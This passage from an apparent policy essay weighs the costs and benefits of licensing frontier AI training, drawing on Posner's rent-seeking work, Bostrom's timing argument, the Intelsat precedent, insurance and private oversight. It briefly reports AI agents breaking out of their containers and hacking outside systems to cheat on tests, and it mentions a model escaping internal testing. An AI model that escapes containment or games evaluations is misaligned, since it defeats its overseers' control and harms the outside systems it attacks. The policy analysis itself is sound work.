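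| Effects included | Cut needed if monopoly losses are $18 billion | If they are $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly losses only | 0.18 points | 0.02 points |
| Also a three-month delay each year | 0.205 points | 0.045 points |
| Also 1,000 deaths a year from delayed treatments | 0.305 points | 0.145 points |
| Also a rise of 0.1 points in risk from other developers | 0.405 points | 0.245 points |

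With monopoly losses alone, the dissipation rate changes the answer ninefold. With everything included, it changes the answer by less than a factor of two. Someone who wants to settle whether a licence is worth having might therefore learn more by studying what it delays than by refining Posner's estimate of rent-seeking. (If the $2.5 billion already includes what patients would pay for the treatments, adding the deaths counts part of the loss twice.)

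If the licence raises risk elsewhere by more than it lowers it among licensed developers, it fails even if it costs nothing.

### Posner's own sums about catastrophe

Posner returned to the cost of government action in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), a book about disasters that could end civilisation. He concentrated on asteroids, abrupt climate change, bioterrorism and a hypothetical accident in a particle collider. In *The Big One*, a long review of the book, Parson (2007) says Posner set aside superintelligent machines that might attack or enslave people because he thought they would need decades of further scientific advance. Peter (2005), in a review titled *Catastrophe*, was disappointed that AI got so little attention. Two decades have now passed, and AI does a growing share of AI research, so Posner's reason for setting such machines aside has largely gone.

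Posner's main tool was "inverse cost-benefit analysis." He divided what society spends each year on preventing a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause, and treated the result as the probability implied by that spending. He concluded that society spends too little if the real probability is much higher.

| Disaster | Yearly spending | Loss | Implied yearly probability | Estimated yearly probability |
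|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-kilometre asteroid that kills 1.5 billion people | $4 million | $3 quadrillion | About 1 in 750 million | 1 in 250,000 |
| Bioterrorist attack that kills 100 million Americans | $2 billion | $1 quadrillion | 1 in 500,000 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 (Parson's guess) |
| Abrupt climate change that cuts American output by a fifth for good | $1.7 billion | $67 trillion | About 1 in 39,000 | Roughly 1 in 100,000 to a few in 10,000 (Parson) |

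The asteroid result is persuasive because no plausible correction would close the 3,000-fold gap between the two probabilities. Insurance Journal (2017) used the same figures to calculate the expected loss, multiplying $3 quadrillion by odds of 1 in 250,000 to get $12 billion a year.

The climate result is much weaker. Posner's book gives the implied probability as 1 in 388,000, which is off by a factor of ten because of an arithmetic slip. Parson also adds spending on energy technology that Posner left out, and moves the disaster a few decades into the future. This makes the implied probability about 1 in 10,000 a year, which is within the range of Parson's estimates, so the existing spending might have been about right. Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?* makes a similar complaint about bioterrorism. It guesses that counting intelligence work, military operations and medical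 research as protection would raise the implied probability to between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A fair calculation for AI would likewise have to include what developers already spend on safety, as well as government programmes.

Parson's most important objection is that Posner compared total spending with total risk. What matters is how much risk the next dollar removes. Suppose that spending E lowers the probability of disaster according to P = kE^(−α), where α measures how well spending works. The best level of spending minimises E + PL, and setting the derivative to zero gives

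E/L = αP

Posner's rule is the special case in which α is 1. Suppose the yearly probability at that best level of spending is 1%, the loss is $10 trillion and α is 0.1. The right amount to spend is then $10 billion a year, but Posner's rule would give $100 billion. If nothing can reduce the risk, the right amount is zero, however large the loss. The break-even risk reduction avoids this problem because it is itself a change in probability.

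Posner's collider example is the closest to a training licence, because the research itself creates the danger and the obvious remedy is to restrict it. He valued the end of the Earth at $600 trillion and put its probability at 1 in 10 million a year. Over ten years, with later losses discounted at 3%, the expected loss is about $500 million, enough to turn a project worth $400 million into one that loses $100 million. Parson instead uses the upper bound of 1 in 500 million a year from a safety study at CERN, the European physics laboratory. His expected loss is only $10 million, so the collider is worth running. The decision depends on whose guess one accepts for a probability that nobody can observe.

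This book need not contradict Posner's scepticism about regulating utilities, though *Posner's Catastrophes, and Ours* (2006), a libertarian review in Mises Daily, said it might be "his most statist work yet". The 1969 article had excluded health and safety rules, and in both works Posner asked whether government action was worth what it cost. The answer is different when the harm is the death of 100 million people rather than high gas bills.

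Posner did, however, lower his standard of proof. One of his objections to regulation in 1969 was that nobody could show its benefits exceeded its costs. In 2004 he was willing to recommend action based on probabilities he had partly made up. He also had more faith in officials by then. Slate's *Risky Business* describes his proposal for a "science court" of experts to review dangerous government research projects, and accuses him of being addicted to rule by experts. A science court for AI would give developers something to lobby over, for the reasons Posner gave in 1974.

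None of this means Posner supported monopoly. His main remedy for climate change was a tax on emissions, which doesn't limit the number of firms in a market. For bioterrorism, he accepted more restrictions on research. The same reasoning could support requiring a licence to train frontier AI, but it gives no reason to limit how many qualified developers can have one.

### Lives lost while waiting for AI

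Posner argued in the same book that people in rich countries gain little from becoming even richer, so extra wealth is unlikely to be worth extra catastrophic risk. If so, the consumer losses from a licence would matter less, though lost medical treatments would matter just as much.

In slides from November, Jones (2025) asks what one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for much faster economic growth. If their satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, they should accept a 33% risk. If extra income loses its value faster than that, the acceptable risk drops to 2% or less. But if AI also halves death rates, it rises to about 25% even in this second case, because people are trading some of their risk of dying from cancer for a risk of dying from AI.

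Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this further. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cure most diseases and reverse ageing. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if everyone's yearly risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching at once then raises life expectancy as long as

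(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the probability that the launch kills everyone. Any risk below 97% passes. If superintelligence added only 20 years to life, the limit would be 33%.

A licence would normally postpone such a system instead of ruling it out, so Bostrom's results on timing are more useful than his 97% figure. If people have 40 years left on average, roughly 2.5% of them die in a year of waiting. Suppose a year of safety research removes a fifth of the launch risk. If that risk is 20%, the chance of survival rises from 80% to 84%, a proportional gain of 5%, which exceeds the 2.5% loss and makes the wait worthwhile. If the risk is 5%, the chance rises from 95% to 96%, a gain of about 1%, which is too small to justify waiting. The best delay in Bostrom's tables is usually a single-digit number of years. He also warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good.

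In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls this kind of argument for acceleration abhorrent. In an online discussion of Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic objects that its calculation assumes away nearly every moral and practical problem and has almost no relevance to policy. The reply is that the calculation isolates one part of a larger question. Bostrom does leave out future generations, and including them would make extinction far worse than a delay. His results also depend heavily on the 1,400-year figure.

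AI's possible medical benefits can dominate the break-even calculation as easily as the risk of extinction can. If AI could end nearly all deaths, a licence that delayed this by 90 days would lead to about 15 million deaths. At Posner's $2 million per life, even a 1% chance of this is an expected loss of about $306 billion, seventeen times the $18 billion. But anyone who includes this loss should also include extinction as the harm. Eight billion lives at $2 million each come to $16 quadrillion, so the licence would break even if it cut the probability of extinction by only 0.002 percentage points. Comparing the largest imaginable benefit of AI with a harm of only $10 trillion would give a meaningless answer, as would comparing the largest imaginable harm with a modest benefit.

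Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a regulator who doesn't know how productive safety research is but promises both to cap the monthly risk of losing control of AI and to delay development by no more than 12 months. Without new safety knowledge, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the cap, so research has to halve the risk almost six times. This takes 17.2 months at the productivity Gan assumes, if the developer devotes all its computation to safety. The regulator has 30 months in total, so no policy can keep both promises if research is less than 57% as productive as assumed.

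If research is productive enough for Gan's proposed schedule, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Gan does not put the two in the same units, but we can compare them with the break-even method. If a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm, cutting its probability by 67 points is worth $6.7 trillion, which exceeds the customers' loss unless five years of services are worth more than about $51 trillion. If the schedule removed the same share of a 1% risk, the benefit would exceed the loss only if those services were worth less than about $690 billion, or $140 billion a year. Frontier AI services might be worth more than that quite soon.

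### Very small chances of very large losses

Some people think cost-benefit analysis doesn't work for risks like these. Martin Weitzman, an economist who studied climate change, argued in his "dismal theorem" that the expected loss can be infinite if the probability of a loss falls too slowly as its size grows. Suppose a $1 trillion loss has a probability of 1%, and each tenfold larger loss is only five times less likely. These losses add $10 billion, $20 billion, $40 billion and so on to the expected loss, so the total is infinite and no precaution is too expensive.

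William Nordhaus objected that this reasoning leads to implausible conclusions. Bailey reports in *How much should we pay to avoid the tiny risk* that Nordhaus showed the theorem implies the world should pay $10 trillion to avoid a one-in-100-billion chance of an asteroid strike, and nobody behaves that way. Capping the loss avoids this problem, since even extinction has some finite value in the sums above, but the result then depends heavily on the cap chosen.

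Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, accept the argument from catastrophic harm as theoretically sound but doubt that it supports restricting AI in democracies, because authoritarian states would continue the research. They also see no reason to think AI's risks are "more infinite" than its benefits, since AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war.

The best reply from supporters of licensing is that AI risk is no longer purely speculative. *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2026, describes a summer in which AI agents broke out of their containers and hacked outside systems to cheat on tests. It calls for enforceable standards and independent oversight. These incidents make some routes to disaster more plausible, but they don't establish a yearly probability of disaster, and they support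 safety conditions much more directly than a limit on the number of developers.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to highly uncertain safety problems and remains largely untested for frontier AI. One response is to improve the inputs. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) notes that the American government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and he wants the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. That should help most with L, because there is no long record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate the probability.

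### Waiting for information

Opponents of early licensing argue that a government that regulates now gives up the chance to write a better rule once it has seen what goes wrong, and that rules are hard to undo. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) made this case in 2025 in comments to the White House's science office.

An example shows when this is right. Suppose there is an even chance that frontier AI is dangerous. If it is, the yearly probability of a $10 trillion harm is 1%, and a licence halves it, which is worth $50 billion a year. If AI is safe, the licence achieves nothing. The licence costs $18 billion a year either way. Licensing at once therefore has an expected value of $25 billion a year, or $7 billion after the cost. If the government instead waits a year and learns whether AI is dangerous, it gives up that year's $7 billion, but from then on it licenses only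 if AI is dangerous, which has an expected net value of $16 billion a year. After two years, the expected total is $16 billion from waiting and $14 billion from licensing at once.

That assumes the government can never repeal the licence. If repeal is easy, the government should license at once, gain the $7 billion and repeal the law if AI turns out to be safe. In this example, waiting is valuable only because the licence is hard to repeal. If the licence cost more than $25 billion a year, waiting would be better even if repeal were easy. The hospital licences outlived their purpose by decades, which is evidence that ICLE's worry about repeal is reasonable.

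The example also assumes that a year is enough to learn whether AI is dangerous. A year without a catastrophe would lower the probability only from 50% to 49.7%, because even dangerous AI would probably have caused no catastrophe in that time. The information has to come from tests, near misses and research. Climate policy involves the same trade-off between waiting to learn more and acting early. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) finds that waiting can be best when learning is fast and the climate changes slowly, and that early action can be best when learning is slow and tipping points arrive fast.

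ICLE's model for delaying regulation is the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004, which barred detailed rules to protect space tourists until 2023 unless there was a serious accident. Companies had to warn passengers of the risks and get their informed consent. But the government kept licensing launches and enforcing safety standards for the general public. People harmed by a runaway AI would be in the position of the public on the ground, whose protection Congress did not delay.

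Winter and Bullock want governments to use the waiting time to hire experts, set up secure testing and obtain the legal powers they may need. This takes years, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will be too late. They reject an FDA-style licensing regime for now, yet they would spend almost unlimited public money on preparation, even with a 95% chance of wasting it. Their case for that spending itself relies on a small chance of an enormous benefit. They can defend treating the two policies differently by arguing that a wasted testing programme costs only money, while a mistaken restriction can also keep useful products from appearing.

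### Which answers depend on one guess

An uncapped licence with clear safety conditions is worth its cost under a wide range of assumptions. If it costs $1 billion a year, and the harm would be $10 trillion with a yearly probability of 1%, it has to remove 1% of the risk to break even. If it costs $5 billion a year and the probability is 0.2%, it has to remove 25% of the risk, which is demanding but conceivable. It is not worth its cost if the probability is below 0.01%, or if the conditions delay valuable products for long.

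The case for a cap depends much more on a single guess about how much safer a smaller group of developers would be under the same rules. Even with no rent-seeking, the cap costs $12 billion a year if running costs are half the price, so it has to cut the yearly probability by 0.12 points more than an uncapped licence does. In Gan's racing model, a common speed limit on three developers reduces the risk far more than removing one of them. If that is right and a government can enforce the limit, the cap is the worse option at any value of L, because it costs more and reduces the risk less. If a government could supervise two developers but not three, the cap might be better.

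A regulator can sometimes choose between rules without first settling how large the danger is. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares taking computation for safety research from customers with taking it from research that makes models more capable. With a fixed limit on what customers may lose, taking it from them early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is smaller to begin with. In both cases the result is within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also cuts capability research.

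Sytsma shows in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026) that more people have reason to acquire a capability as it gets cheaper to copy, so a licence that is worth its cost at first can later stop being worth it. Suppose a capped licence cuts the yearly risk by 0.4 points at first, and the benefit halves each year as others catch up. If the licence costs $18 billion a year, its benefit exceeds its cost in the first two years and falls below it from the third year on.

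## Choosing a design that keeps the losses small

Posner suggested three ways to reduce the waste from competition for monopolies. A government can make a monopoly less valuable, make it more expensive to obtain, or make it hard for applicants to improve their chances by spending more. The terms of a training licence can do all three, but most of the terms that save money also reduce safety somewhat.

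### Terms of an ordinary licence

If the number of licences is not capped, developers have little to lobby for except delaying or disqualifying a rival. But the agency may end up with more developers than it can supervise. Fees can pay for more inspectors, but a flat fee would burden newcomers most, so it makes sense to tie the fee to what each developer spends on training.

Published technical conditions leave lobbyists less room to influence decisions than vague ones do, but they can miss new dangers. The agency could keep the power to act on unlisted dangers, provided it had to give its reason in writing and apply the new condition to existing licensees within, say, 90 days. Established developers would then gain little from exaggerating a danger to keep a rival out, because they would soon have to meet the same condition.

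Deadlines limit the losses from delay, but the law has to settle what happens when the agency misses one. Suppose five developers each plan three frontier runs a year, and the agency has two teams that take eleven weeks over each review, about as long as METR took to study Anthropic. The agency receives fifteen applications a year and can finish nine. If a missed deadline counts as approval, six runs a year go ahead without a full review. If it counts as refusal, the deadline doesn't protect developers from delay. A compromise is to let the developer start training but make it stop at an agreed point until the agency has finished, which is safe only if the model can't become dangerous before that point. It would be better to add staff. Two more teams of the size METR used, about five people in all, would be enough to review all fifteen applications if the agency could find people with the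 right skills.

High thresholds spare small developers the cost of complying. If the threshold rises with the frontier, some older models stop needing a licence each year, but the agency could still require their developers to protect them from theft and report incidents. The agency also needs the power to lower a threshold when someone finds a cheaper way to build a dangerous model.

An expiry date makes the legislature reconsider the law, and one might have ended the hospital licences decades earlier. But a deadlocked Congress could let an AI licensing law lapse just when models are most capable. Renewal also gives those who lobbied on the original bill another chance to influence the law. If only the licence requirement expired, and the duties to report incidents and guard models continued, the government would at least stay informed after a lapse.

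A licensing law should also keep antitrust law in force, as Posner assumed, so that licensed developers can't agree on prices or divide up customers. The drawback for safety is that developers may be afraid to warn each other about dangers. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that companies risk breaking antitrust law if they share technical safety information directly with each other, and suggests that a third party could pass it on. A narrow exemption for sharing this information would do buyers little harm. An exemption for agreements to slow development would be much riskier, because a cartel might also want to delay new models.

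### Selling licences to the highest bidder

A government that caps licences has to choose among qualified applicants. When Posner wrote in 1974, the Federal Communications Commission awarded television licences after hearings at which each applicant tried to prove it would best serve the public interest. He defended a proposal to auction them instead. Hearings use up real resources, such as the time of lawyers and witnesses, whereas a winning bid only moves money from the station's owner to the taxpayer. Applicants might still spend money rigging the auction, so Posner wanted penalties severe enough to make honest bidding cheaper.

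In the earlier $18 billion example, a perfect auction would save the $16 billion that developers would otherwise spend on rent-seeking. The $2 billion deadweight loss would remain, because customers would still pay the higher price. The auction would also give the government up to $16 billion a year in revenue from the cap, and therefore a reason to keep the cap after it stopped being useful.

The larger problem is that the highest bidder may be the least careful. Suppose a licence would bring either of two developers $16 billion a year before safety spending. One would spend $3 billion of that on safety and the other $1 billion. The careful developer can bid up to $13 billion and the careless one up to $15 billion, so the careless one wins. Neither bid reflects the harm an accident would do to the public.

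The government can reduce this problem by admitting only bidders that meet a safety standard. If meeting it really costs $3 billion, the careless developer loses its advantage. Even then, the auction will favour whichever qualified bidder spends least on precautions the standard leaves out. That hardly matters for a television station, but those precautions may be the important ones for a frontier developer, since nobody yet has a complete set of tests for dangerous capabilities.

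### Bidding for an exclusive right

Harold Demsetz proposed in 1968 that firms should compete for a natural monopoly by offering low prices to customers. The firm with the best offer would win the franchise, an exclusive right to serve the market. This could reduce both the deadweight loss and the rent-seeking cost. In the widget market with a $240 machine, competing firms should bid the price down from 7 cents to the break-even price of 6 cents. Joskow adds that the scheme needs enough bidders and that they must not collude.

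Williamson (1976), in *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies*, doubted that such bidding could replace regulation in most of these industries. Joskow thinks it suits rubbish collection and ambulances, because the service is easy to describe and a company that loses the contract can take its vehicles to another town. It works much less well in industries with large sunk costs and changing technology. A long contract can't provide for everything that might happen. A short contract discourages the winner from investing in equipment it may not have time to pay off, and at renewal the winner knows more about the costs than anyone bidding against it. Someone then has to adjust the terms and settle disputes, which in effect makes them a regulator.

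Williamson's example was cable television in Oakland, California. The city chose the company that offered basic service at the lowest price, $1.70 a month. Construction then fell behind schedule and cost more than the company had expected. The company asked for easier terms, and the city granted many of them because cancelling the franchise would have meant more delay and probably a lawsuit. Most customers also bought a larger package, and the city had not chosen the company based on that package's price.

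Oakland may have been an unusually bad case. Joskow cites later studies of city cable franchises that did not find such serious problems. But he also says that many early American gas, electricity and telephone franchises broke down because the contracts could not keep up with changes in costs and technology. By 1920 more than two-thirds of the states had set up commissions to regulate utilities.

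A contract for frontier AI would go out of date much faster than one for cable television. If the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls thirteenfold a year, a price that just covers running costs in January will be thirteen times those costs by the next January. The government could write automatic price cuts into the contract, but it would have to guess how fast costs would fall and set prices for models that don't exist yet and whose quality nobody can specify.

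Renewal would be even harder. After five years of exclusivity, the losing developers would have sold or redirected their chips, and their researchers would have left. Only one developer might then be able to bid.

### Comsat and Intelsat

The United States has already created a legal monopoly in a new and strategically important technology. In 1960 AT&T told the FCC it planned an international satellite telephone system. The government didn't want AT&T to own it. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), officials expected AT&T to serve mainly rich countries, where most of the telephone traffic was, but they wanted to win influence in poorer countries during the Cold War.

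In 1962 Congress authorised a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat. Telephone and telegraph companies held half of its shares and the general public the rest. Two years later the United States and its allies founded Intelsat, an intergovernmental organisation that owned the satellites. Comsat managed them and was the only American company that could buy capacity directly from Intelsat.

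The *United States Code, 2004 Edition* (2004) lists the conditions Congress attached. Comsat had to obey antitrust law. The FCC had to ensure that charges were reasonable and that all authorised companies had fair access to the satellites. Suppliers were to compete for equipment contracts. Congress reserved the right to repeal the law at any time and left room for other satellite systems if the national interest required them.

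Intelsat's founding agreement was also temporary, and the members had to negotiate permanent terms later. The founding agreement gave the United States 60.1% of the votes, but important decisions needed some support from allies. The permanent terms took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40% and ended Comsat's role as manager after a transition.

The system worked. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the world by 1969, when 500 million people watched the moon landing, according to GAO's *Competition Issues in International Satellite Communications* (1996). Hahn and Kroszner report in *Lost in Space* (1990) that capacity grew from 150 circuits on the first satellite to more than 100,000 on 14 satellites. Intelsat also earned an average return of over 14% a year for 15 years.

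Hahn and Kroszner accepted that one network may have been cheapest when the market was small. By 1990, they argued, economies of scale existed only within each satellite, so once customers needed several satellites, different companies could own them without wasteful duplication. The domestic market supported this view. In 1970 the FCC invited proposals for satellites serving the United States, and it lists eight applications for complete systems. More than half a dozen systems eventually appeared. A private business line from New York to Los Angeles could cost less than a third as much as a comparable line from New York to London, although competition may not explain the whole difference.

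International rivals found it much harder to enter because Intelsat helped decide whether they could. Member countries had to consult Intelsat about any proposed competitor, so the competitor had to show its business plan to the organisation it hoped to take customers from. The competitor had to prove that its satellites would not interfere with Intelsat's signals, a technical condition that protected everyone. It also had to avoid causing Intelsat "significant economic harm", which the agreement did not define. Intelsat counted roughly every circuit a private rival planned as one it would lose, even if the rival offered a different service. Regional systems owned by Intelsat's members passed easily.

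Cowhey and Aronson write in *Great Satellite Shootout* that a small company called Orion began the challenge to Intelsat's monopoly in March 1983. President Reagan declared in 1984 that competing systems were in the national interest. PanAmSat, the first private American competitor, launched a satellite in 1988, four years after it applied to the FCC. In 1989 Intelsat found that Orion would cause it significant economic harm, and let Orion go ahead only after the American and British governments promised that Orion's services would stay limited.

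American rules also limited private satellites' connections to the public telephone network, and GAO reports that the government did not plan to lift the last of these restrictions until 1997. Competition for telephone calls instead came mainly from fibre-optic cables, which served 37 countries in 1988 and nearly 100 in 1996.

By then Intelsat itself wanted to change. Hecker (2005), in *Telecommunications*, explains that competitors objected to its immunity from lawsuits and its tax advantages, while some of its own members thought decisions among so many governments took too long. Congress pressed for privatisation in the *Open-market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act* (2000), and Intelsat became a private company in July 2001, more than sixteen years after Reagan's decision.

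Intelsat achieved what its founders wanted, but its protection lasted long after the original case for it had weakened. The test of economic harm was a large part of the problem, because it assessed newcomers by how much they would cost Intelsat. A licensing law for AI can include a safety condition, the equivalent of the interference test, and leave out any test of whether existing developers would lose business.

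### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's 2025 report recommends Intelsat as a model for an international project to build AGI, but takes no position on whether there should be one. It points out that AGI would have far greater military importance than communications satellites. The United States also depends more on its allies this time, because key suppliers of advanced chips and chip-making machines are in Taiwan and the Netherlands.

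Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favours such a project and includes a draft treaty. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough for most decisions, but major ones would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The project would hire one or more existing companies to develop the AI. Every founder would have a switch that could shut down the data centres, so that no country could take control alone.

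The project would hold a temporary monopoly to give it time to slow down at dangerous moments. Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations outside it, and the project could change that threshold. This repeats the worst feature of Intelsat, since the monopolist would again decide who could compete with it. A separate agency that judged outside training runs only on safety would avoid this conflict of interest, though it would make the monopoly harder to maintain.

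The draft copies Intelsat's temporary terms. Members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. If AGI took a long time, the temporary terms could last until 2045, about twice as long as Intelsat's did. Companies would also have good reason to lobby for the development contract, just as they would for a national exclusive right.

### Insurance, audits and private oversight

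A government can make developers pay for the harm they cause instead of requiring permission in advance. This keeps the market open, but a developer can't pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns. Compulsory insurance partly solves this problem. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $100 billion and puts the yearly chance of a disaster at least that large at 0.5%. It has to charge at least $500 million a year. If a precaution would halve the chance, the insurer can cut the premium by $250 million, so the developer has a reason to take the precaution if it costs less than that. But if the disaster would do $10 trillion of harm, the precaution is worth $25 billion a year to the world, a hundred times the discount.

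Insurance can also make people less careful, because someone else will pay for the damage. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurers reduce risk overall under two conditions:

- Something must already be making the insured firms too careless, such as a race with rivals, overconfidence, or too few assets to pay for the harm they might cause.
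- The insurer's efforts to prevent losses must outweigh the moral hazard. It can inspect firms, charge risky ones more, leave them to pay part of any loss, and refuse to cover those that ignore safety rules.

Whether insurers make that effort depends on the type of risk, firm and insurer, and on the structure of the insurance market. Some insurers have underpriced risk to win customers or accepted box-ticking in place of real precautions. Trout expects insurance to work best against catastrophic accidents that do not come from a product's ordinary use, because customers and competitors do little to discourage them.

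Trout thinks frontier AI could meet these conditions, but only if the government writes the insurance requirement carefully. He says it should cover catastrophic risks at a few major developers and encourage them to use one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. It should also bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the subject but did not fund the paper.

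A single compulsory insurer would bring back part of the problem Posner described. If no developer can train a frontier model without cover, a refusal to insure has the same effect as a refusal to license. If the insurer is a mutual, the established developers own the body that decides whether a newcomer can compete with them. The law would need to guarantee cover to any developer that met published conditions, and let rejected developers appeal to someone outside the industry.

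Independent audits are a smaller barrier to newcomers, because a developer can keep training during an audit. Auditors can reveal weak security or exaggerated safety claims, but the law must give someone else the power to stop a dangerous run based on their findings. A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor may also look for a lenient one.

Ball proposes that private bodies oversee developers under government authority. A public commission would license several of these bodies, and developers could join any one of them or none. Each body would set safety and security standards and audit its members every year. In return, its members could not be sued for harm that customers caused by misusing their models. Members would lose this protection if they behaved recklessly or deceitfully. They would also remain liable for harm from their own use of a model, for example if it escaped from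 internal testing.

Ball prefers this to relying on lawsuits, because juries award very different sums for similar harms and only about half of the money reaches the victims. Competition between the private bodies should also keep compliance costs down, though it could tempt them to weaken their standards to attract members. To prevent this, the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, and every developer it had certified would immediately lose its protection. That threat might fail if all the leading developers joined the same body, since the government might hesitate to expose the whole industry to lawsuits at once.

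Insurance and private oversight partly conflict. If certified developers can't be sued for misuse, insurers have no reason to charge them more for being careless about it. A government could combine the two by protecting certified developers only against smaller claims, an option Ball mentions, and requiring insurance for larger ones.

| Measure | Does training need permission? | Main cost to newcomers | Main safety weakness |
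|---|---|---|---|
| Uncapped licence | Yes | Waiting for a decision | The tests may miss a danger |
| Liability with compulsory insurance | Yes in effect, if developers need cover before training | The premium | Harm above the insured amount |
| Independent audit | No | The auditor's fees | Auditors can only report |
| Private oversight, as Ball proposes | No | Fees and yearly audits, if they join | Careless developers can stay out |

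An uncapped licence is most useful against a harm so large that nobody could pay for it afterwards. For smaller harms, insurance or audits can provide much of the same protection without making every developer wait for an official decision.

### Signs that a licence is failing

A licence can fail by protecting established developers or by not protecting the public. Most warning signs of these failures also have innocent explanations, so an outside reviewer would need to check further before blaming the licence.

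| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| No new developer gets a licence for several years | Frontier training has become too expensive | Whether developers are still entering in countries without a licence |
| Applications wait in long queues | Several developers applied at once | Whether newcomers wait longer than established developers with similar models |
| The agency refuses applicants without giving a safety reason | The reason is a security secret | Whether a judge has seen the reason and accepted it |
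| Established developers often object to newcomers' applications | They understand the dangers best | Whether they meet the conditions they want to impose |
| Prices rise relative to running costs | Research has become more expensive | Whether licensed developers are spending the extra money on research |
| The agency never refuses or changes a training plan | Developers prepare their applications well | Whether licensed models later cause incidents that the reviews missed |

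An agency is unlikely to volunteer evidence of its own failure, so the law should make it publish waiting times, refusals and the reasons for them, with separate figures for newcomers. The law can also set a trigger for outside review. For example, if newcomers waited twice as long as established developers for two years running, a review would begin, and any restriction that the reviewers could not justify on safety grounds would expire.
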